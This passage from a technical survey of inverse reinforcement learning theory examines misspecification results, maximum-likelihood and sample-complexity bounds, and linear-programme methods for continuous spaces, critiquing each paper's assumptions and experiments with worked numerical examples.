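These are worst cases over all possible rewards, and restricting the reward can make the error much smaller. On the rail, suppose the true weights on s² and a² are both 1, and the analyst assumes a discount factor of 0.9 when the true value is 0.95. The fitted weights are then 1.09 on s² and 1 on a². Skalse and Abate also suggest restricting the reward, but this helps only if the true reward belongs to the restricted set.

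Small errors in the observed policy can cause a similar failure. A driver who values one road 0.001 more than another takes it on 50.025% of trips, and a driver with the opposite preference takes it on 49.975%. Telling them apart would take roughly 15 million recorded trips. Skalse and Abate proved that, because of cases like this, no model in which the policy varies continuously with the reward can guarantee a distance below 1 when the observed policy may be slightly wrong. The distance exaggerates the harm here because it ignores the reward's scale, and choosing the wrong road would lower the driver's reward by only 0.001 per trip.

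Misspecification is hard to avoid by learning the model of behaviour along with the reward. According to Skalse and Abate, Armstrong and Mindermann showed in 2018 that a preference for simple explanations is not enough to learn both from one data set. The misspecification theorems all concern finite sets of states and actions, and they matter much less if the aim is only to imitate behaviour.

### Updating the reward and the policy together

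*Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* treats fitting as a problem with two levels. The upper level chooses the reward parameters θ that make the demonstrations most probable, and the lower level finds the best policy for those parameters. Instead of solving the lower level each time, the algorithm takes one step on each level per round:

1. Compute Q for the current policy and reward.
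2. Make the new policy's action probabilities proportional to exp Q.
3. Take one trajectory from the expert and one from the new policy.
4. Compute the discounted sum of the reward's gradient along each trajectory, and move θ in the direction of the expert's sum minus the policy's.

The danger of alternating is that the policy lags behind the reward, so step 4 compares the expert with the wrong policy. The proof shows that the largest error in Q after each round is at most γ times the previous error, plus a constant times the latest change in θ. With γ = 0.99, the lag can build up to 100 times what one round adds. Over K rounds, the algorithm uses a step size proportional to 1/√K, so the lag shrinks at the same rate. Guided cost learning alternates in much the same way, but without a proof.

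The average squared length of the likelihood's gradient then also falls in proportion to 1/√K. The length itself falls roughly in proportion to 1/K^(1/4), so making it ten times shorter takes 10,000 times as many rounds.

For a linear reward, a small gradient means that the feature counts nearly match. The paper also proves that, for such a reward, the highest average log-likelihood equals the negative of the highest entropy that the feature counts allow (−0.90 and 0.90 in the earlier example with three trajectories). For a neural-network reward, the theorem guarantees only an approximate stationary point.

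The proof assumes exact values of Q, infinitely long trajectories and a fresh expert trajectory in every round. States may be continuous if the influence of the starting state fades quickly enough under every policy, but the set of actions must be finite because the entropy is a sum over actions. The reward's gradient must also stay bounded and vary smoothly with θ. A multilayer network generally meets these conditions only while its weights stay bounded, and the algorithm does not limit them.

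The experiments went beyond the theorem by using simulated robots with continuous actions and replacing the first two steps with soft actor-critic. Zhang and colleagues blamed this reinforcement learning algorithm for some of adversarial IRL's poor transfer. From a single demonstration, the better of two versions earned between 84% and 101% of the expert's reward on five tasks. In the transfer test with the disabled Ant, the learned reward led to a score of 187.7, compared with 320.2 for the true reward. The results table lists 130.3 for adversarial IRL, the same score Fu and colleagues had published, so it was probably not a new run.

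### Counting samples

Renard and colleagues replaced the exact values with estimates from samples. Their reward is linear, and the absolute values of its weights sum to at most 1. The sets of states and actions are finite.

The policy update needs Q for every state and action, including those the current policy never reaches. Renard and colleagues therefore assume a generative model, meaning a simulator that can start from any state-action pair. From each pair, they run B trajectories, ending each one with probability 1 − γ after every step. A reward h steps away is then included with probability γ^h, so the undiscounted sum of rewards in a run estimates the infinite discounted sum.

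After T rounds, the algorithm averages the reward weights. The expert's shortfall is how far it falls below the highest possible reward plus entropy. By the theorem, the expected shortfall under the average reward is proportional to 1/√T, plus small terms for cutting the demonstrations short and for cases where no allowed reward fits the expert. Reducing the shortfall to ε takes a number of samples proportional to 1/ε². A constant reward doesn't automatically make the shortfall zero, because the entropy bonus then makes the uniformly random policy the only optimal one.

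The proof bounds how far the policy lags behind the changing reward, much as in the 2022 algorithm. It also uses a standard result about gradient descent to limit how much worse the sequence of weights can do on average than the best fixed weights.

Learning a policy close to the expert's takes more samples. The expert's shortfall is proportional to the relative entropy between the expert's policy and the learned one, averaged over the states the expert visits. By a standard inequality, relative entropy is at least twice the square of the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of actions. Guaranteeing that the policies are within ε of each other in this distance therefore takes a shortfall of order ε², and hence about 1/ε⁴ samples.

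These totals count only the learner's simulated samples. Neither bound includes the number of demonstrations, because the proof treats the learned weights as if they didn't depend on which demonstrations the expert gave. If the expert gave only one demonstration, running the algorithm longer wouldn't stop it from fitting the chance details of that demonstration.

The totals also rely on B staying fixed as ε shrinks, which can't be right in general. For example, in a problem with one state and two actions, neither of which earns any reward, the best policy is 50/50. Suppose B and the weight on entropy are both 1. If the run for one action happens to last two steps longer, it collects an extra 2 log 2 in entropy bonus, and the next policy is 80/20. Further rounds repeat this kind of error without reducing it. B must therefore grow as ε falls, and a rough calculation puts the totals nearer 1/ε³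 and 1/ε⁶. Renard and colleagues acknowledge that controlling this variance may take a large batch, and they leave benchmark tests to future work.

The policy bound also depends on how often the expert visits the least-visited state. Suppose that state accounts for one visit in 1,000, the discount factor is 0.9 and the weight on entropy is 1. With a shortfall of 0.01, the bound allows the two policies to differ there by up to 0.71, on a scale from 0 to 1. When states are continuous, any single state usually has probability zero, so the bound gives no information.

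## Linear programmes with proofs for continuous spaces

Two algorithms with proofs for continuous states use an older model in which the expert always takes the best available action. Each condition for the expert's optimality is then an inequality that is linear in the reward. This makes it possible to search for a reward with a linear programme, which minimises a linear function subject to linear inequalities. Standard solvers find the global minimum, so this approach needs neither restarts nor repeated solving of the forward problem.

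### The finite-state version

Suppose there are finitely many states, and label the expert's action a₁ in every state. Let T be the table of transition probabilities for a₁, Pₐ the table for another action a, and R the list of rewards. The expert's action is strictly best everywhere if, for every other action,

(T − Pₐ)(R + γTR + γ²T²R + …) > 0

in every state. The second bracket is the value of following the expert, and the first compares where the two actions lead. Ng and Russell derived the non-strict version of this condition in 2000.

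An analyst who estimates T and Pₐ from samples may get some of the inequalities wrong. In 2019, Komanduru and Honorio proved how many sampled transitions are enough for a linear programme to still find a correct reward. According to Dexter and colleagues, this sample size grows roughly with the square of the number of states. Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues (2021) also analysed finite problems, but studied the error in the whole set of rewards that fit the expert.

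### Replacing the table with coefficients

Dexter and colleagues extended the finite-state programme to a state s that varies continuously between −1 and 1. They use an orthonormal basis, which is a list of functions φ₁, φ₂ and so on whose squares each integrate to 1 and whose products with one another integrate to 0. Suitably scaled sines and cosines are an example. They write the density of the next state as

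Pₐ(s′|s) = Σ Zᵢⱼ φᵢ(s′) φⱼ(s),

with a separate matrix Z for each action, and the reward as R(s) = Σ αᵢφᵢ(s). Because the basis is orthonormal, multiplying two coefficient matrices gives the coefficients for two transitions in a row. The optimality condition becomes

αᵀFₐφ(s) > 0, with Fₐ = (I + γT + γ²T² + …)(T − Zₐ),

for every state and every other action, where T is now the coefficient matrix for the expert's action. The algorithm has five steps:

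1. For each action, draw n starting states uniformly at random, take the action once from each, and record the next state.
2. Estimate Zᵢⱼ, for i and j up to k, as twice the average of φᵢ(s′)φⱼ(s). Set all other coefficients to zero.
3. Compute Fₐ from these estimates.
4. Choose a covering set, meaning a list of states such that every state is within a distance c of one on the list.
5. Find the α with the smallest sum of absolute values for which αᵀFₐφ(s) is at least 1 at every state on the list, for every other action.

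Requiring at least 1 rules out the zero reward, and minimising absolute values favours a simple reward with few non-zero αᵢ.

For example, suppose the expert's action moves a hand along a rail to a position s′ with density (1 + sin πs′)/2, so the hand is more likely to land in the right half. The only other action has density (1 − sin πs′)/2, and neither density depends on where the hand starts. Two basis functions, a constant and sin πs, are enough, and the optimality condition requires only that the weight on sin πs be positive. The programme returns R(s) = sin πs, which gives the expert's action an average reward of ½ and the other action −½.

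This reward is highest halfway between the centre and the right end. An expert whose reward is R(s) = s prefers the right end, but would choose the same action. The algorithm guarantees only a reward under which the expert is optimal, so this reward is a correct answer even though it differs from the expert's.

### The margin and the sample bound

The guarantee depends on how much better the expert's action is than the alternatives. Dexter and colleagues measure this with a definition adapted from Komanduru and Honorio. A problem is β-separable if some reward, with coefficients whose absolute values sum to 1, makes αᵀFₐφ(s) at least β for every state and every action other than the expert's. The rail example is 1-separable. If β is close to zero, even the most favourable reward gives the expert's action only a slight advantage, which small errors in the estimated dynamics can reverse.

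Their main result, Theorem 6, also uses a number ρ that limits how fast αᵀFₐφ(s) can change with s when the coefficients' absolute values add up to 1. Let Δ be an upper limit on the sum of absolute values in any row of Z, and |A| the number of actions. The theorem assumes that

- β is greater than cρ, so the covering set is fine enough;
- Δ is less than 1/(2γ);
- the coefficients beyond the first k add up to at most (β − cρ)(½ − γΔ)²/8 in any row.

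The algorithm then returns a correct reward with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of transitions for each action is at least

n = 512 k² ln(2k²|A|/δ) / [(β − cρ)²(½ − γΔ)⁴],

or 32k² ln(2k²|A|/δ) if that is larger.

For example, suppose β = 0.04, cρ = 0.02 and the estimate of Fₐ is off by 0.005. The absolute values of the programme's coefficients then sum to at most 1/(0.04 − 0.005) ≈ 28.6. At the states on the list, the true advantage is at least 1 − 28.6 × 0.005 ≈ 0.86. Between those states it can fall by at most 28.6 × 0.02 ≈ 0.57, so it stays above zero everywhere. The same argument works for any error in Fₐ below 0.01.

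The estimate of Z must be far more accurate than that, because an error in one transition affects the prediction of every later one. With β − cρ = 0.02, γΔ = 0.25, k = 5, three actions and δ = 0.05, the formula requires about 6.6×10¹⁰ transitions to estimate the 25 coefficients for each action. Collecting them would take 18 hours per action in a simulator that produces a million transitions a second, and about a century on a robot that records 20 a second.

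Dexter and colleagues prove that, for sufficiently smooth densities and a basis of sines and cosines, the required number of samples grows as 1/β³, up to a logarithmic factor. Halving the margin β therefore requires about eight times as much data.

### What the conditions exclude

If the basis includes a constant function, the condition Δ < 1/(2γ) can hold only when the discount factor γ is below ½. This is because every density must integrate to 1, which forces the first row of Z to be 1, 0, 0 and so on, making Δ at least 1. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to a discount factor of 0.99, which is common in control. In the calculation above, γΔ = 0.25 means that γ is at most 0.25, so a reward three steps away counts for less than 2% of an immediate one.

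The algorithm may still work when the condition fails. In the rail example, Fₐ is the same for every γ, so the programme finds a correct reward whatever the discount factor. The condition comes from the proof, which bounds the effect of r transitions by Δʳ, even though the average of a reward over possible future states can never exceed the reward's maximum.

The smoothness condition for sines and cosines also requires a lot of noise, because it limits a sixth derivative of the transition density to about 800Δ. If a command moves the hand by a fixed amount plus Gaussian noise, and γ is 0.4, the noise must have a standard deviation of at least 0.48, ignoring the ends of the interval. On a 60-centimetre rail, that is about 14 centimetres per step. The condition is sufficient rather than necessary, but a proof that relies on it does not cover precise robots.

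Dexter and colleagues also assume, for simplicity, that the expert takes the same action in every state. This loses no generality in a finite problem, where an analyst can relabel the actions in each state. In a continuous space whose dynamics vary smoothly with position, however, the theorem covers only an expert who never changes action. Suppose an operator pushes right when the hand is left of the cup and left when it is right of the cup. The values of the two pushes also vary smoothly, so they must be equal where the operator switches. The expert's advantage shrinks to zero there, so the problem isn't β-separable for any positive β.

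Besides the expert's exact policy, the algorithm requires a reward that depends only on the state.

### Tests outside the theorem's range

Dexter and colleagues tested the algorithm on random problems with polynomial transition densities. Estimating the first k rows and columns of Z took fewer samples than their bound required, for k = 5, 15 and 25. In tests of the whole algorithm, log(1/δ), where δ is the observed failure rate, rose linearly with n/k², as the theorem predicts for a fixed problem.

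However, the second test used γ = 0.7 and Δ = 1.45. The theorem requires Δ to be below 1/1.4 ≈ 0.71, about half the value used. The test also violates the weaker condition, Δ < 1/γ ≈ 1.43, that the proof uses to bound the error in Fₐ. The results suggest that the algorithm works beyond the cases covered by the proof, but they don't test the guarantee.

The scoring is also open to doubt. Dexter and colleagues count a returned reward as correct if αᵀFₐφ(s) is positive at 100 states, and their printed formula uses the estimated Fₐ. The linear programme already enforces this inequality for the estimated Fₐ at 40 states, so a reward that is wrong under the true dynamics could pass. This objection does not apply if the printed formula is a misprint for the true Fₐ. They also ran a more direct check on several problems, simulating six transitions from each of 100 starting states and averaging over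 6,000 samples. The expert's action earned the most from every starting state.

They expected the omitted coefficients to be tiny because polynomials are infinitely differentiable, but the coefficients fall only in proportion to 1/i. This is because a series of sines and cosines treats the two ends of the interval as joined, and these polynomials generally differ at −1 and 1. The slow decay makes the theorem's third condition hard to meet with a small k.

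### More than one state variable

The main theorem covers a single state variable. With more variables, an engineer could use products of one-dimensional basis functions, but the covering set would grow exponentially with the number of variables. At 40 points per dimension, the 14 dimensions of the seven-joint arm would require about 2.7×10²² points. Dexter and colleagues think this growth is probably unavoidable without further assumptions, because it also occurs in finite problems with many variables.

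They avoid it when the state splits into groups of variables that move independently for any given action. An engineer can then solve a separate problem for each group and add the rewards. The computing time is proportional to the number of groups and exponential only in the size of the largest one. To support this assumption, they cite evidence that people break complicated movements into parts. A robot arm doesn't satisfy the assumption, because swinging the upper arm also moves the forearm, and a joint's angle and velocity must stay in the same group.

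### Continuous actions through duality

Kamoutsi and colleagues drop the restriction to finitely many actions. They also allow any expert policy, including a random one, and let the cost depend on both the state x and the action a. Take any function u of the state and define the slack of an action as

c(x,a) + γE[u(x′) | x,a] − u(x).

If u(x) is the lowest discounted cost achievable from x, the slack is the extra cost of taking action a now and acting optimally afterwards. It is never negative, and it is zero for the best action.

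The converse also holds. Summing the discounted slack along a trajectory cancels every u term except u(x₀), so the total cost equals u(x₀) plus the total slack. If the slack is never negative, no policy has an average cost below the average of u(x₀), and an expert with zero slack attains this bound. An expert is therefore optimal for a cost c if and only if some u makes the slack non-negative everywhere and zero on average along the expert's trajectories. This is linear programming duality applied to occupancy measures.

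For the hand on the rail with a cost of s² + a² and a discount factor of 0.9, the slack is 2.43(a + 0.59s)², which is the negative of the habit reward from the maximum-entropy version of this problem. Taking this expression as the cost and setting u = 0 gives the same slack, so duality doesn't remove the ambiguity between the two costs.

Both conditions are linear in c and u. Kamoutsi and colleagues write c and u as weighted sums of given functions and look for the weights that minimise a tolerance ε. They allow the slack to be as low as −ε and the expert's expected discounted slack to be as high as ε. The expert is then within ε(2 − γ)/(1 − γ) of optimal for the learned cost, or within 101ε when γ is 0.99.

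They also state that the best policy for the learned cost performs nearly as well as the expert under some cost that fits the expert. This guarantees very little, because a cost of zero always fits. The useful guarantee concerns the expert's performance under the learned cost.

### Ruling out constant costs

Constant costs satisfy both slack conditions exactly, so Kamoutsi and colleagues add a normalisation constraint that requires the slack to integrate to 1 over all states and actions. This excludes a constant cost paired with its true value function, because the slack is then zero everywhere.

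The constraint is fully effective only when ε is zero. In the paper's test problem, the state and action both range from −10 to 10, and γ is 0.99. With a cost of zero and u = −0.25 everywhere, the slack is 0.0025 for every state and action. The slack integrates to 1 over the state-action space, which has an area of 400, and its discounted sum along any trajectory is 0.25. A cost of zero is therefore allowed at ε = 0.25, and a solution is informative only if ε is well below that.

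The normalisation constraint also does not distinguish a cost from its potential-shaped version, because adding a shaping term to the cost and the matching potential to u leaves the slack unchanged.

### Sampling the constraints

The slack condition has to hold for infinitely many states and actions. Kamoutsi and colleagues draw N of them at random and impose the condition only there. They assume that costs and dynamics vary at a limited rate, so a condition that holds at one point nearly holds at nearby points. Their theorem gives the N needed for the condition to hold everywhere, within an extra tolerance, with probability at least 1 − δ.

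Suppose one state variable and one action variable each run from 0 to 1, the slack changes by at most 10 per unit of distance, and the extra tolerance is 0.1. Each sampled point then covers only points within 0.01 of it. With 13 unknowns, as in the paper's experiments, and δ = 0.05, the paper's formula gives about 5.6 million constraints. For the two-joint arm, which has four state variables and two torques, the same settings give about 5×10¹⁶.

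Kamoutsi and colleagues acknowledge this exponential growth and describe the method as suitable for small and medium-sized problems. They suggest sampling constraints where the expert goes, which might reduce the number needed. But the expert is optimal only if the slack is non-negative everywhere, and sampling this way would leave the places the expert avoids mostly unchecked.

A second theorem covers the case where the analyst has only recorded trajectories and a simulator. It also bounds the number of demonstrations needed, and this bound grows with the square of the largest feature value and with 1/[(1 − γ)²ε²]. For the paper's test problem, with ε = 0.1 and 95% confidence, the bound exceeds 3×10¹⁵ demonstrations of 300 steps each. One feature, x²a², accounts for much of this because it reaches 10,000. The printed proof bounds the errors from the demonstrations and starting states but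 uses exact transition probabilities, so it does not justify the theorem's claim about simulated transitions.

### The one-dimensional experiment

The test problem has linear dynamics, x′ = −1.5x + a + noise, and a true cost of x² + a². The programme built the cost from nine functions, including x² and a², and built u from three. Kamoutsi and colleagues ran it 1,000 times for each setting. The learned cost met the theorem's condition in a larger share of runs as the number of sampled constraints increased. Estimating the dynamics from simulated transitions required many more constraints.

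They also compared the expert's cost with the lowest possible cost under the learned cost function, and the gap nearly vanished when N was large. To save computation, they made this comparison using the average of the 1,000 learned cost functions. Averaging removes much of the random error, so the result is weaker evidence of how a single run would perform.

The problem suits the method, because the method's functions can represent the true cost and very nearly the true value function. As described, the problem also breaks one of the theory's assumptions, because from x = 10 with a = −10 the hand lands near −25, well outside the permitted range. The experiment doesn't measure how close the learned cost is to x² + a², or how well the learned cost works under different dynamics.

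### Polynomials instead of samples

More recently, Wang, Zhang and Ringh (2025), in *Consistent inverse optimal control for discrete-time nonlinear stochastic systems*, start from the same duality conditions but replace the random constraints with a polynomial approximation of the slack. They require this polynomial to be a sum of squares, or a combination of such sums with the limits on states and actions, which guarantees that it is non-negative throughout the permitted range. The rail expert's slack, 2.43(a + 0.59s)², is already a single square. The resulting problem is convex.

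The number of coefficients grows more slowly than the number of sampled constraints. A polynomial of degree 4 has 210 coefficients for the two-joint arm's six variables and 12,650 for the seven-joint arm's 21. At degree 8, the seven-joint arm needs about 4.3 million coefficients, and no one knows in advance what degree a task requires.

Wang and colleagues prove that the expert's total slack approaches zero as the polynomial degrees and then the number of demonstrations grow without limit. The proof gives no rate, so an engineer can't use it to decide how many demonstrations to collect. It assumes known, noisy dynamics and an expert who starts from every part of the state space. They leave identifiability for later research, noting that costs of a² and a⁴ both make doing nothing optimal. They tested the method on a linear-quadratic regulator, a temperature controller and an inverted pendulum.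 On the pendulum, controllers based on the learned cost handled changed conditions and errors in the dynamics model better than behavioural cloning did.

Wang, Ringh and Zhang (2026), in *Consistent inverse optimal control for infinite time-horizon discounted nonlinear systems*, extend the consistency result to deterministic dynamics and noisy recordings. The linear programme uses averages of powers of the states and actions, which noise distorts. For example, if position errors have a standard deviation of 1 centimetre, the average squared position is too high by 1 square centimetre, which the analyst can subtract. Higher powers need similar corrections. The method requires the distribution of the noise, which an engineer can obtain by calibrating the sensors.

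Statistical guarantees for continuous spaces now also exist for an expert who acts with some randomness. In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) prove a bound for linear rewards on the relative entropy between the expert's trajectories and the learned policy's. Its excess over the lowest value that the chosen features allow shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. The theorem covers continuous states and actions and doesn't require the expert to visit every state. It applies to the exact minimiser of the maximum-causal-entropy objective, so relying on it still requires solving the softened forward problem accurately.
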